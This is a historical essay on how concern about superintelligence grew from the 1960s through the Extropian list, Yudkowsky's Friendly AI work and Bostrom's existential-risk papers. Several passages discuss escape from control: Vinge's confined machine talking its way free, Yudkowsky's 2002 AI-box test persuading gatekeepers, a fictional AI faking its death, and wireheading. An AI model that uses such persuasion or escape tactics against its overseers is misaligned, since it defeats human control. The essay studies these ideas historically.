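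The timeline also selects for people who were worried. A reader complained in the comments under *AI Risk & Opportunity* that it left out all the intelligent people who were sceptical. Muehlhauser asked for pre-1993 criticism of the relevant ideas, and Samuel's reply to Wiener would have been a good example. Someone in the thread said that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular.

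There may not even have been a lapse to explain. One answer to a forum question, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, is that about the same share of writing on AI dealt with its risks then as now, but the total has grown a thousandfold, so five texts from the 1980s would correspond to five thousand today. The answer includes no count of publications, so it is only a guess. It also leaves out organised work. Good asked for an association in 1970, and nobody founded anything like it for at least twenty years.

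### Failed predictions and the AI winters

In 1965, the year of Good's paper, Herbert Simon, who had also been at Dartmouth, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Early programs gave some grounds for such hopes, but their methods did not extend to harder problems. Bostrom explains why with the example of a program that searches for a proof by trying every combination of five axioms. Finding a five-line proof takes at most 3,125 attempts, but finding a fifty-line proof could take about 9 × 10³⁴, more than any computer could ever try.

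The British mathematician James Lighthill emphasized this problem in a 1973 report for the Science Research Council, which funded AI research in British universities. He found some value in automation for particular tasks and in computer models of the brain. He was harshest about building general-purpose robots, the work meant to connect the two. The council then cut its support. The cuts fell hardest on the work closest to Good's machine, and serious AI research continued at only a few British universities.

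American funding also fell in the mid-1970s. It recovered in the early 1980s, when Japan announced a large programme to build "fifth-generation" computers and other countries copied it. Companies built hundreds of expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a narrow subject such as medical diagnosis, but the systems were expensive to maintain. By the late 1980s a second AI winter had begun, and Bostrom reports that even academics avoided the name "AI".

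If the winters kept AI researchers from discussing the danger, researchers should have discussed it most when hopes were high. The dates only partly fit this prediction.

| Period | Mood in AI | What people in or close to the field said |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to the mid-1970s | High hopes | Samuel denied the danger in 1960 |
| Mid-1970s to about 1980 | First winter | Minsky and Edward Fredkin expressed concern in McCorduck's book of 1979 |
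| Early to late 1980s | Boom | Minsky (1984), Solomonoff (1985), Jack Schwartz (1987) and Moravec (1988) discussed machines surpassing people |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Second winter | Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist, published his essay in 1993 |

The explanation fits the boom of the 1980s well but not the first period, when researchers expected human-level machines within a generation and still said almost nothing about the danger. The winters can explain why concern failed to grow after 1974, but not why there was so little of it before then.

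The best direct evidence comes from Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He told McCorduck that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. Some colleagues agreed with him but thought talking about it would do harm, and others told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI would arrive. Fredkin thought it would be too late by then, because machines might go from clever to extremely clever within hours. This is only one man's account of his own experience, but it supports the idea that researchers stayed silent because they thought AI was a long way off.

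They may also have been right to feel little urgency. According to an article on Transcend Media Service, some researchers tried to build self-improving machines and learned through "bitter experience" that intelligence becomes harder to increase as it grows. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko is a plausible example. It had rules of thumb for designing fleets in a naval war game, along with rules for changing those rules, and it won the American championship in 1981 and 1982. But it never became generally intelligent, and Lenat turned to writing out common-sense knowledge by hand. A few such failures show that the methods of the time soon reached their limits, which was a fair reason to expect a long wait, but they are weak evidence about what would happen once somebody found better methods.

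The mathematician Jack Schwartz had low expectations of AI but a clear view of what could follow if it succeeded. In 1987 he wrote that if artificial intelligence was possible at all, the first successes could lead swiftly to superintelligence and to "a new history". That year he took charge of the Pentagon office that funded much American AI research, and he cut its AI spending severely.

### Critics with other worries

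Joseph Weizenbaum, also of MIT, was the best-known critic of AI inside the field. His program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to use such programs on patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as judging a defendant or treating a patient, even if computers could do them. He feared that people would willingly give up their judgement, which is a different concern from machines taking it.

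Weizenbaum's later writing had a similar target, the arrogance of the people who promoted AI. In 1983 The New York Review of Books published his review of a book by McCorduck and the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum about Japan's computer programme. He quoted their prediction that intellectuals who ignored the new technology would end up in "a quaint museum of the intellect". He suggested that, with one phrase changed, Goebbels might have said it to the intellectuals of Germany.

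Weizenbaum's kind of criticism could explain the silence only if it drew away people who would otherwise have worked on machines escaping control, and there is little sign that it did. Fredkin thought Weizenbaum wanted to stop time, which Fredkin considered impossible. He wanted instead to make sure that the right people built AI first. The two men were opponents, and neither seems likely to have taken up the other's cause if his own had not existed.

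The explanation from nuclear war has better evidence. In the early 1980s, American computer scientists founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility to oppose reliance on computers in nuclear weapons systems. One founder, Terry Winograd, had written SHRDLU, a program that followed typed instructions about simulated blocks and was among the most admired achievements of early AI. This was the kind of association Good had asked for, and it included a leading AI researcher, but it was devoted to a different danger. A faulty warning system could already have killed millions of people, so it is easy to see why they put that danger first.

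This still does not show that its members would have turned to superintelligence without the missiles. Showing that would require statements from the time by people who took Good's argument seriously but were putting it aside, and none has been found. The dates are consistent with the explanation, since interest grew after the Cold War ended, but the internet spread in the same years and could also account for the growth.

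### Fiction, posts and money

Some of the most detailed thinking about machines escaping control was in novels. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads across computer networks, improves its own intelligence, protects itself, gathers resources and fakes its own death to grow in secret. Muehlhauser pointed out that Bostrom later gave academic names to several of these ideas. Vinge claimed that "recognition of the cataclysm spread" through the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but of the four works he cited, three were fiction and two were his own.

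Scientists may well have avoided the subject because it sounded like science fiction. Even in 2019 Wilks described *Superintelligence* as "much more akin to science fiction" than to philosophy, and advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask whether the author knew the technology. Minsky and Fredkin clearly knew the technology, yet they had little success. The reasons Fredkin reported hearing from his colleagues did not include the subject's resemblance to fiction. Fiction also helped to spread the ideas, since Minsky published his warning as an afterword to a story.

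The lack of posts, journals and donors explains the narrower fact that nobody worked on the subject full time. Good was a professor of statistics, and Minsky and Moravec had posts in AI, so they could write a few pages about superintelligence without risk to their jobs. A student could not have made a career of it. No journal collected what they wrote, either. In 1993 Vinge wanted to cite Good's rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find the source, so he asked his readers for help.

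Money alone would probably not have been enough. Fredkin was wealthy and one of the most worried people in the field, but the prize he endowed in 1980 rewarded making machines more capable. It offered $100,000 for the first computer to beat the world chess champion, and the makers of IBM's Deep Blue won it in 1997. It is not obvious what else Fredkin could have paid for. In 1980 there were no systems on which to test a safeguard, and neither Good nor Wiener had left a list of problems for researchers to solve. Philosophers found theoretical work to do twenty years later, when there were still no such systems, so part of the obstacle was that nobody had yet described the work.

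### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge's argument for the singularity begins with speed. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can imagine the results of an action before they try it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that could do this even faster would produce a change as great as the rise of humanity. He took the rest of his argument from Good's paragraph, but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

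Vinge's dates depended on computer hardware. He reported on a workshop held in August 1992, where most participants thought that computers would match the processing power of the brain in ten to forty years. That gives 2002 to 2032, close to his own range of 2005 to 2030. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that each nerve cell does far more computing than people assume, so computers might be too weak by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap would close in about 15 years and the second in about 50. Vinge admitted that in the second case the singularity might never happen, because hardware progress might level off before anything "woke up".

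The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could keep a superhuman machine physically confined or bound by rules, and use its results safely. Vinge doubted that confinement would work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. During one of the masters' eight-hour working days, the prisoner would have over 900 years to think. Over a few years, Vinge thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

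Vinge's example is persuasive about speed, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to escape, as a human would, and that his masters act on his advice. Vinge doubted that speed alone was enough, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. The prisoner could also learn about the outside world only as fast as his masters let information in. They could protect themselves by asking few questions and checking every answer, but a machine restricted in this way would be much less useful.

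Vinge used that loss of usefulness to argue against binding rules. He said that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. In 1966 Cade had made nearly the same point about restricting data, but Vinge does not cite him. The competition argument seems to be the stronger of Vinge's two, because it does not depend on the machine's goals. But it assumes that nobody can enforce a common limit on all the competitors, which Vinge asserted without proof.

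He spent much of the essay on another route to the singularity, in which computers and networks would increase human abilities. He had hoped this route would be safer, but concluded that some of the proposals for it were frightening too.

Vinge offered less on control than Good had in his 1970 paper, but his essay was much easier to come across. NASA kept a copy on its technical reports server, with a notice allowing anyone to copy and distribute the whole text. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, had asked Vinge for an article on the subject, and *Whole Earth Review* published a revised version as Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). Brand wrote in his introduction that the idea had "haunted" him since he read one of Vinge's novels, and that people often named "True Names" as an inspiration to the pioneers of online computing. Vinge had also just won the Hugo Award,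 the main prize in science fiction.

The association with fiction may have put scientists off, but it also brought Vinge readers who already used the internet and could pass the essay on. His writing reached the young Yudkowsky, among others. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity for two weeks on the Extropians' email list, and Vinge joined in. In a later talk at a computing conference, Vinge (2005) called the singularity the most likely future that was not a disaster. His view of it may have grown milder, or he may only have become more pessimistic about the alternatives.

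## The view that an online circle of futurists revived the concern

When Bostrom opened his institute at Oxford in 2005, people on a few email lists had been arguing about superintelligence for more than ten years. Most were programmers, students and science-fiction readers doing this in their spare time. Beard and Torres give such people a large part in the revival. A stronger version of this view is that a few dozen people worked out the main ideas outside the universities, that one of them founded the first organisation devoted to the problem, and that philosophers then put the results into academic form.

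### From Drexler to the Extropians

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. Drexler also expected AI systems to do engineering far faster than people. He warned that self-copying machines could destroy the living world, and that a government with capable enough machines might no longer need its citizens. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for these technologies. Drexler both wanted and feared them, and the circle around Yudkowsky later took much the same attitude to AI.

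Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, saw an early draft of the book after he moved to California in 1984. He then worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA, and joined the Extropians' email list when it opened in 1991. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces the Extropians to 1988, when Max More and Tom W. Bell, then students at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy*. Max More combined transhumanism with a strong belief in free markets. Many Extropians wanted to abolish the state, and Tom W. Bell proposed a stateless community in international waters.

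The Extropians were at first hopeful about most of what they discussed, which included AI, space settlement, private money and freezing the dead for later revival. Their politics also made it awkward to worry about a technology that one careless group could use to kill everyone, because the obvious remedies involve governments.

Bostrom joined the Extropians' list in 1995. Three years later he and other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bell and Taillandier report that it aimed to "bring transhumanism to academic respectability" and welcomed a wider range of political views. The founders evidently thought that the list would not win over academics by itself. More than fifty people contributed to Bostrom's FAQ about transhumanism.

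### Hanson's debate on the singularity

The best record of what the circle believed in 1998 is the debate on Vinge's essay. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which Hanson published afterwards, lists thirty-four invited commentators. They include Good, Minsky, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, so Hanson was trying to reach well beyond the Extropians. Thirteen people sent comments before the discussion opened to everyone. The fifteen posts Hanson selected from the open discussion came from only eight people, including Finney, and Hanson wrote four of the posts himself.

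In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) told the list that conversations about the singularity had rarely gone deep enough into any one topic to make much progress. Ten days later, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth", by which Hanson meant sudden and very rapid growth in the world economy. He asked Yudkowsky which known processes he would accept as comparable, and suggested several, including evolution, the growth of cities and scientific progress.

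This was a fair demand, because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion and any estimate of its speed depends on what one compares it to. People will have decades to react if machine intelligence grows as cities do, but they may have very little time if it arrives as human beings did among the other animals. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about this ten years later, in the blog posts that make up *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected improvements to spread gradually through many firms, while Yudkowsky thought that a single project might pull far ahead of everyone else.

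The Extropians therefore had no shared belief in Good's intelligence explosion to pass on to others. But the list gave Yudkowsky years of practice defending his view against people who knew the subject and disagreed.

### Yudkowsky's first plan

Yudkowsky was born in 1979 and had no university education. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine. Pournelle was answering people who predicted famine and feared nuclear power, and Yudkowsky grew up thinking of them as villains. He later came across a page by Vinge on greater-than-human intelligence and decided at once to make the subject his life's work.

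He was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list, on 18 November 1996. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" His reasons are clearest in an exchange with Bostrom in December 1998. They amount to this argument:

1. If some things really are right or wrong, a sufficiently intelligent mind will find out which.
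2. A mind that knows what is right will do it.
3. So a superintelligence will act rightly without moral instructions from people.
4. Delay probably makes things worse, so people should build one soon.

Yudkowsky admitted that if step 2 was false, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying. Bostrom rejected that step, pointing out that some very intelligent people are wicked and that recognising the good is different from wanting to do it. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into a superintelligence, including a high value on human survival.

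Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers chose the wrong values, or if two values conflicted. A machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He thought it better to have the machine look for correct answers than to give it a particular set. He also compared the singularity to a gigantic truck that nobody could stop or divert.

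Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should climb aboard the truck early and get into the driver's seat. He thought safeguards could make Yudkowsky's nightmare unlikely, such as a clause letting humans overrule the machine's other rules by democratic decision. He hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on controlling a superintelligence, though he seems never to have published one under that description. In another post that month, *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, he still described superintelligence as a wise ultimate aim, but hoped people would first think more about what could go wrong.

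Bostrom saw that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, and Yudkowsky saw how easily a written list of values could lead to disaster. Each underrated the other's point, but the later case for alarm needs both. If intelligent machines developed good motives on their own, nobody would have to specify their values, and if specifying values were easy, it would not matter that such machines can have bad motives.

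### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky was slow to change his mind. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Yudkowsky (1999) still wrote of having enough superintelligence to reach the same truth from any starting point, although he mentioned that the starting conditions might matter. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution for achieving superintelligence. He discussed the idea with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel at a Foresight Institute gathering in May 2000, and in July they launched the Singularity Institute. The institute set out to build a superintelligence, unlike the association that Good had asked for in 1970.

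By 2001 Yudkowsky had added Friendly AI to his plans. He later described it as a contingency plan for the unlikely case that life had no objective meaning for a superintelligence to discover. He still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that the real break came from a science-fiction story he never finished. The plot needed a physical effect that forced a certain outcome without any mind planning it. He already had two examples of processes that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. This imaginary effect was a third, and it led him to the general idea of an "optimization process", one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

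This undermined step 2 of his old argument. A machine of this kind has a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a function that scores each outcome, and it picks the actions that lead to high scores. With a different function, the same machine would pursue different outcomes just as competently, without ever having to determine whether they are good. Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run.

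A reader called Roko objected under the post that not every mind works like this, and that there was no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves come to do so. Yudkowsky agreed that human beings do not maximise a single function, but he stood by the insight. Given Roko's objection, the idea of an optimisation process shows that a very capable machine could have a worthless goal, but not that the machines people actually build will pursue one goal so relentlessly.

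*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to late 2002, but does not date the change at the institute he founded. He decided then that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code, and he lost standing as a result among people who wanted to build general AI.

The date is fairly uncertain. Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. Yudkowsky was also telling the story to teach readers how to admit a large mistake, which gave him some reason to make the break with his earlier view look cleaner than it was. The list archives confirm his original view, but the only evidence for why he changed his mind is his own memory.

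### What he added to the argument

*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was a long technical document about how to design a machine's goals. Yudkowsky argued that a machine would not rebel out of resentment, as a slave might, because resentment is a product of human evolution. He proposed making friendliness the machine's only ultimate goal. Its other goals, including its own survival and improvement, would matter only as means to that one.

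The document also named ways such a system could fail. In what Yudkowsky called a "subgoal stomp", a means replaces the end it was meant to serve, as when a program that earns money to pay for medicine ends up pursuing only money. In "wireheading", a machine tampers with its own measure of success. One of his remedies was to have the machine treat its programmers' instructions as evidence about what its goals should be, not as the final definition of them. The machine could then regard a mistake in the instructions as a mistake and help correct it. This was much more specific than Good's 1959 advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings, but Yudkowsky had no working system to test any of it on.

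*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about which values to give the machine. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and that it act where those wishes agree. He did not want one group of programmers to fix its own morality for all time. The proposal is closer to Bostrom's side of the 1998 exchange than to Yudkowsky's, because Bostrom had expected a superintelligence to be able to work out how people intended their moral system to apply to particular cases. But nobody knows how to carry out the calculation, and people's improved wishes might not agree on very much.

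Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press, reached a more academic readership. In it he distinguished technical failure, in which the machine does not do what its makers designed it to do, from philosophical failure, in which it works as designed but they wanted the wrong thing. He also gave a new illustration of how steady effort can produce a sudden result. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built a pile of uranium and graphite, layer by layer. Whether the reaction grew or died out depended on the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to. Over ten thousand rounds, an average of 1.0006, the value they reached, multiplies the neutrons about 400 times, while an average of 0.9994 leaves about one in 400. The physicists added bricks at an ordinary pace, but the pile behaved quite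 differently once the average passed 1.

The example is a reply to people who infer from slow progress in AI that any later change must be slow too. It doesn't show that machine intelligence has a threshold of this kind, an assumption that was also the weak step in Good's argument.

Yudkowsky had started another email list, SL4, for people who could discuss the singularity calmly. It was named after the highest of his "shock levels", a scale of how strange a future a person could face without alarm. In 2002 he also ran a rough test of Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He played a confined machine in typed conversations with two people who were sure that they would not let it out, and both of them did. Two volunteers prove very little, and nobody else can judge the arguments that worked on them because Yudkowsky refused to publish the conversations. The result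 still counts against relying on a guard's confidence that he will not give in.

### From boundless expansion to existential threat

Yudkowsky's turn was part of a wider change that the political theorist Apolline Taillandier has studied. Her *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* compares libertarian, liberal and conservative ideas of a posthuman future, which range from revolutionary change, through gradual and ethical improvement of human beings, to reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation can last. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) draws on mainly American sources since the 1960s and finds that transhumanists expected one of three things to bring such a future about: free individuals who use technology on themselves, the market, or a rational adding up of people's interests over the long term.

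The third answer suits a concern with extinction much better than the other two. An individual can choose to risk his own body, and a market can correct a bad product after it fails, but neither helps if the first failure kills everyone. Bell and Taillandier find this reasoning in Bostrom, who held that such dangers leave no chance to learn by trial and error and that states should therefore work together to prevent them. They regard this as a clear departure from the Extropians' rejection of the state.

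Taillandier's studies show that transhumanists could become alarmed without abandoning transhumanism. Bostrom and Yudkowsky still wanted the posthuman future but had come to think that people could lose it. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, describes a later reversal of transhumanist optimism as a deliberate strategy of effective altruists. That strategy cannot explain the change of 2002, which came before effective altruism existed as a movement. A history of political ideas also does not by itself show why particular people changed their minds, and Yudkowsky's own account of his change is mostly about how goals work and contains hardly any politics.

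### Who said it first

The claim that the circle came before the philosophers depends on dates, and some of the evidence survives.

| Idea | In the circle | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A machine's motives matter more than its off switch | Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue about motives, 1998 | Good, 1970 |
| High intelligence does not guarantee good motives | Bostrom on the list, 1998 | Minsky comes close, 1984 |
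| Species-destroying technologies allow no trial and error | A text by Bostrom and other transhumanists, 1999 | Bostrom's paper, 2002 |
| People should speed up protective technologies before dangerous ones | Yudkowsky's "selective support", 2001 | Bostrom's "differential technological development", 2002 |

The last two rows fit the view that the circle came first, because ideas from the 2002 paper on existential risks had appeared in transhumanist writing one to three years earlier. But Bostrom was the 1999 text's lead author, and he circulated his 2002 paper as a draft, so it is hard to say whether he or Yudkowsky first had the idea in the last row.

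The table also shows that the circle included philosophers, so it is wrong to set one against the other. Bostrom was a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics when he argued with Yudkowsky, and he signed his posts with the department's name. More, who founded the Extropians, was also a philosopher. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) is dated 9 April 1997, five months after Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity". Bostrom revised the paper that October and again on 19 September 1998, the last day of Hanson's debate, so we cannot tell from the surviving version what he thought before he read the others.

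The archives have a much larger gap at the start because members had agreed to keep discussions from before 1998 private. Some posts from 1996 and 1997 have become public anyway, including Yudkowsky's announcement, but the first five years of the list are missing, as are most of Bostrom's early posts, if he wrote any. There is also no record of conversations at Foresight gatherings. An idea that first appears in a 1998 post may therefore be several years older, and may have come from someone whose name no longer appears anywhere.

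### Why would anyone outside the circle listen?

Even if every idea had started on the Extropians' list, that would not explain why professors and company founders later took an interest, since thousands of email lists have discussed unusual ideas that everyone else ignored. Defenders of this view can reply that the circle's members were also active beyond email lists.

In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning that listed Bostrom's institute as its sponsor. Yudkowsky posted almost every day until 2009, on probability, evolution, quantum mechanics and ethics as well as AI. He thought people needed to reason better before they could judge the danger of AI, since humanity might get no second chance with a superintelligence. Readers who came for advice on thinking clearly could encounter the argument about AI some weeks later.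 In 2009 these posts became the first content on LessWrong, a site where readers could publish their own. Yudkowsky also wrote a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero applies the same methods of reasoning.

Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile article in the *New Statesman*, grants that Yudkowsky had spent two decades "influencing some of the world's most powerful people" with blogging and fan fiction. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who helped to found DeepMind two years later, commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 confession. Legg told him that working out how to make AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for the answer would probably not be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in arriving early at a bad outcome. Legg's comment shows that he read the blog and took it seriously enough to argue,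 but he had been thinking about machine intelligence for years, so it does not show that the blog gave him the concern.

The blogs were less good at persuading experts who wanted a compact argument. Ben Goertzel, another researcher who hoped to build general AI, had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), he reported that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the institute's fear. He had to construct one himself before he could dispute it. The institute had done little to help such readers. By its own count in March 2012, it had more peer-reviewed papers due out that year than it had published in the previous eleven years. Until then, a professor checking the reasoning would have had to assemble it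 from a few book chapters, some long web documents and several hundred blog posts.

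## The view that philosophical argument revived the concern: Bostrom's work from 1997 to 2014

Supporters of the philosophical explanation think that Bostrom supplied the clear argument Goertzel could not find in 2010. On their account, professors and engineers could take the danger seriously only after somebody had defined the terms, separated the premises and answered the obvious objections. Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), credits him with bringing order to ideas that might never have survived outside the part of the internet where they began. Bostrom had been active there himself, so this explanation is about the effect one member of that circle had when he began to write as a philosopher.

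### A philosophy that makes predictions

Bostrom was born in Sweden in 1973. He studied philosophy, logic and mathematics at Gothenburg, philosophy and physics at Stockholm, and computational neuroscience at King's College London. The encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom* gives the title of his doctoral thesis as *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000). In it, he examined how evidence can mislead us because only people who exist can collect it.

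In "Predictions from Philosophy?", Bostrom proposed a kind of philosophy that aims to predict the future. He complained that politicians and the popular press handled the largest questions about the future because scientists found them too difficult, and he thought that philosophers who learned enough science could do better. One of his examples was the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Suppose one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw a ball from one of them and it is number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if you chose the small urn and one in a million if you chose the large one, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that you chose the small one. Carter and Leslie applied the same reasoning to birth order. Being roughly the sixty-billionth human born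 is less surprising if humanity ends fairly soon than if trillions of people are still to come.

Bostrom was unsure in this paper whether the argument worked, and by 2002 he had decided that it did not apply to our case. But the argument helps explain why a philosopher of probability became interested in extinction.

Another of his examples was a "philosophy of superintelligence", which he said nobody had yet founded. He put the chance of superintelligence within 40 years at more than 50%. He asked whether programmers could make such a machine good in advance, and whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions. He left most of these questions open but worked through one about motivation. He imagined a machine that understands its own design and can change any part of it, and whose makers reward it with pleasure for solving a physics problem. The machine would see that it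 could turn the pleasure on directly and would ignore the physics. Bostrom concluded that such a machine needs a goal outside itself, such as actually solving the problem, because falsely believing it had succeeded would not achieve that goal.

Bostrom called this discussion naive and oversimplified, but readers can check the argument. He last changed the paper in September 1998, and it describes much the same failure that Yudkowsky listed as "wireheading" in 2001. Bostrom did not mention that the cure has an awkward consequence. A machine whose only goal is pleasure is useless but might leave the world alone, whereas the cure gives it lasting goals for the outside world. Both men later came to fear machines with such goals.

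### The brain's computing power

"How Long Before Superintelligence?" argued against the view that the failures of AI had settled the matter. Bostrom (1997) had a version ready by 10 December 1997, nine months before Hanson's debate on the singularity. He estimated the brain's processing power by multiplying 10¹¹ nerve cells by 5,000 connections per cell, 100 signals a second per connection and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. He treated this as an upper limit because many nerve cells seem to do the same work. For a lower figure he used Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, which Moravec had obtained by working out how much computing a robot needs to do the work of the retina and scaling up to the whole brain.

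The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. That speed would have to double about six times to reach the lower figure and sixteen times to reach the upper one. Bostrom expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on whether each doubling took 12 or 18 months.

He then used these numbers to explain the AI winters. For decades AI researchers had worked with machines that performed about 10⁶ operations a second, which he compared to an insect's brain. If human intelligence needs at least a hundred million times that speed, the failures of the 1970s and 1980s show very little about what researchers could do with better hardware. This argument removed one of the most common reasons for ignoring the subject, although it didn't guarantee that anyone would know how to use the hardware.

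Bostrom's hardware forecast held up well. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that an IBM computer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods for a much longer study of the brain's computing power, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is within Bostrom's range, was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain.

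The part about software was much weaker. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that within fifteen years neuroscientists would know enough to copy the basic principles of the brain. In 2005 he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had only outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, had never denied that there was a case against it, and thought the chance was below 50%. He also said very little about danger. He called it contentious whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would obey people or at least not harm them, but expected people to build them either way.

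### Existential risks as one subject

In "Existential Risks" (2002), Bostrom grouped very different dangers together because they call for the same unusual kind of management. People cannot learn from a first failure, and neither evolution nor culture has prepared them for disasters of this size. A country that pays to prevent extinction receives only a small share of the benefit, so every country has a reason to leave the work to others. Because these points hold whatever the cause of the disaster, a reader who doubted that superintelligence was possible could still agree that somebody should study extinction, and would then find AI on the list next to nuclear war and asteroids.

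The paper's argument about AI is only a paragraph long. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, and kills the person who asked. For further analysis he referred readers to Yudkowsky's document on Friendly AI. So in 2002 the detailed thinking about AI still came from the online circle, and Bostrom contributed the category in which he placed it.

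Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He called this a subjective opinion, and it does not follow from the indirect evidence he surveyed, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. But he argued that even a risk of about 1% would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake. He also proposed "Maxipok", a rule of thumb that people should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster.

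*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". The bar is high, since Bostrom classes a conventional world war as an "endurable" risk. That seems reasonable for picking out disasters that nobody can ever repair, but a poor guide to how much a disaster matters to the people who suffer it. The definition has lasted anyway. Bostrom reworded it in *Existential Risk* to refer to humanity's "potential for desirable future development", and the review article *Extinction of the human species* adopts that wording.

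### One percentage point against ten million years

In "Astronomical Waste", published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003, Bostrom asked how much is lost when people are slow to settle space. He assumed that our region of the universe contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay. He thought the loss would be vastly greater if civilisations ran simulated people on computers instead.

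Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favour speed. A delay takes some years off a future that could last for billions, while extinction removes all of it. Suppose a civilisation in space would produce value at a steady rate until a fixed date a billion years from now, and people have a 99% chance of creating one. Raising the chance to 100% adds a hundredth of the total, as much as ten million more years would. If the chance starts at 50%, one more percentage point is worth almost twenty million years, because it is a larger share of what people could expect. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom could say that one point of risk was worth a delay of over ten million years.

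The result depends on several assumptions. Well-being must add up across people, including those who will exist only if humanity survives. Later lives must count as much as earlier ones, and most of them must be worth living. A civilisation that escapes today's dangers must also then be safe for a very long time.

| Assumption about the future | Delay worth accepting to remove a 1% risk of extinction now |
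|---|---|
| Steady value for a billion years | 10 million years |
| The same, but value counts for 0.1% less with each year that passes | About 10 years |
| The same, but with a 1% risk of extinction in every later century | About 100 years |

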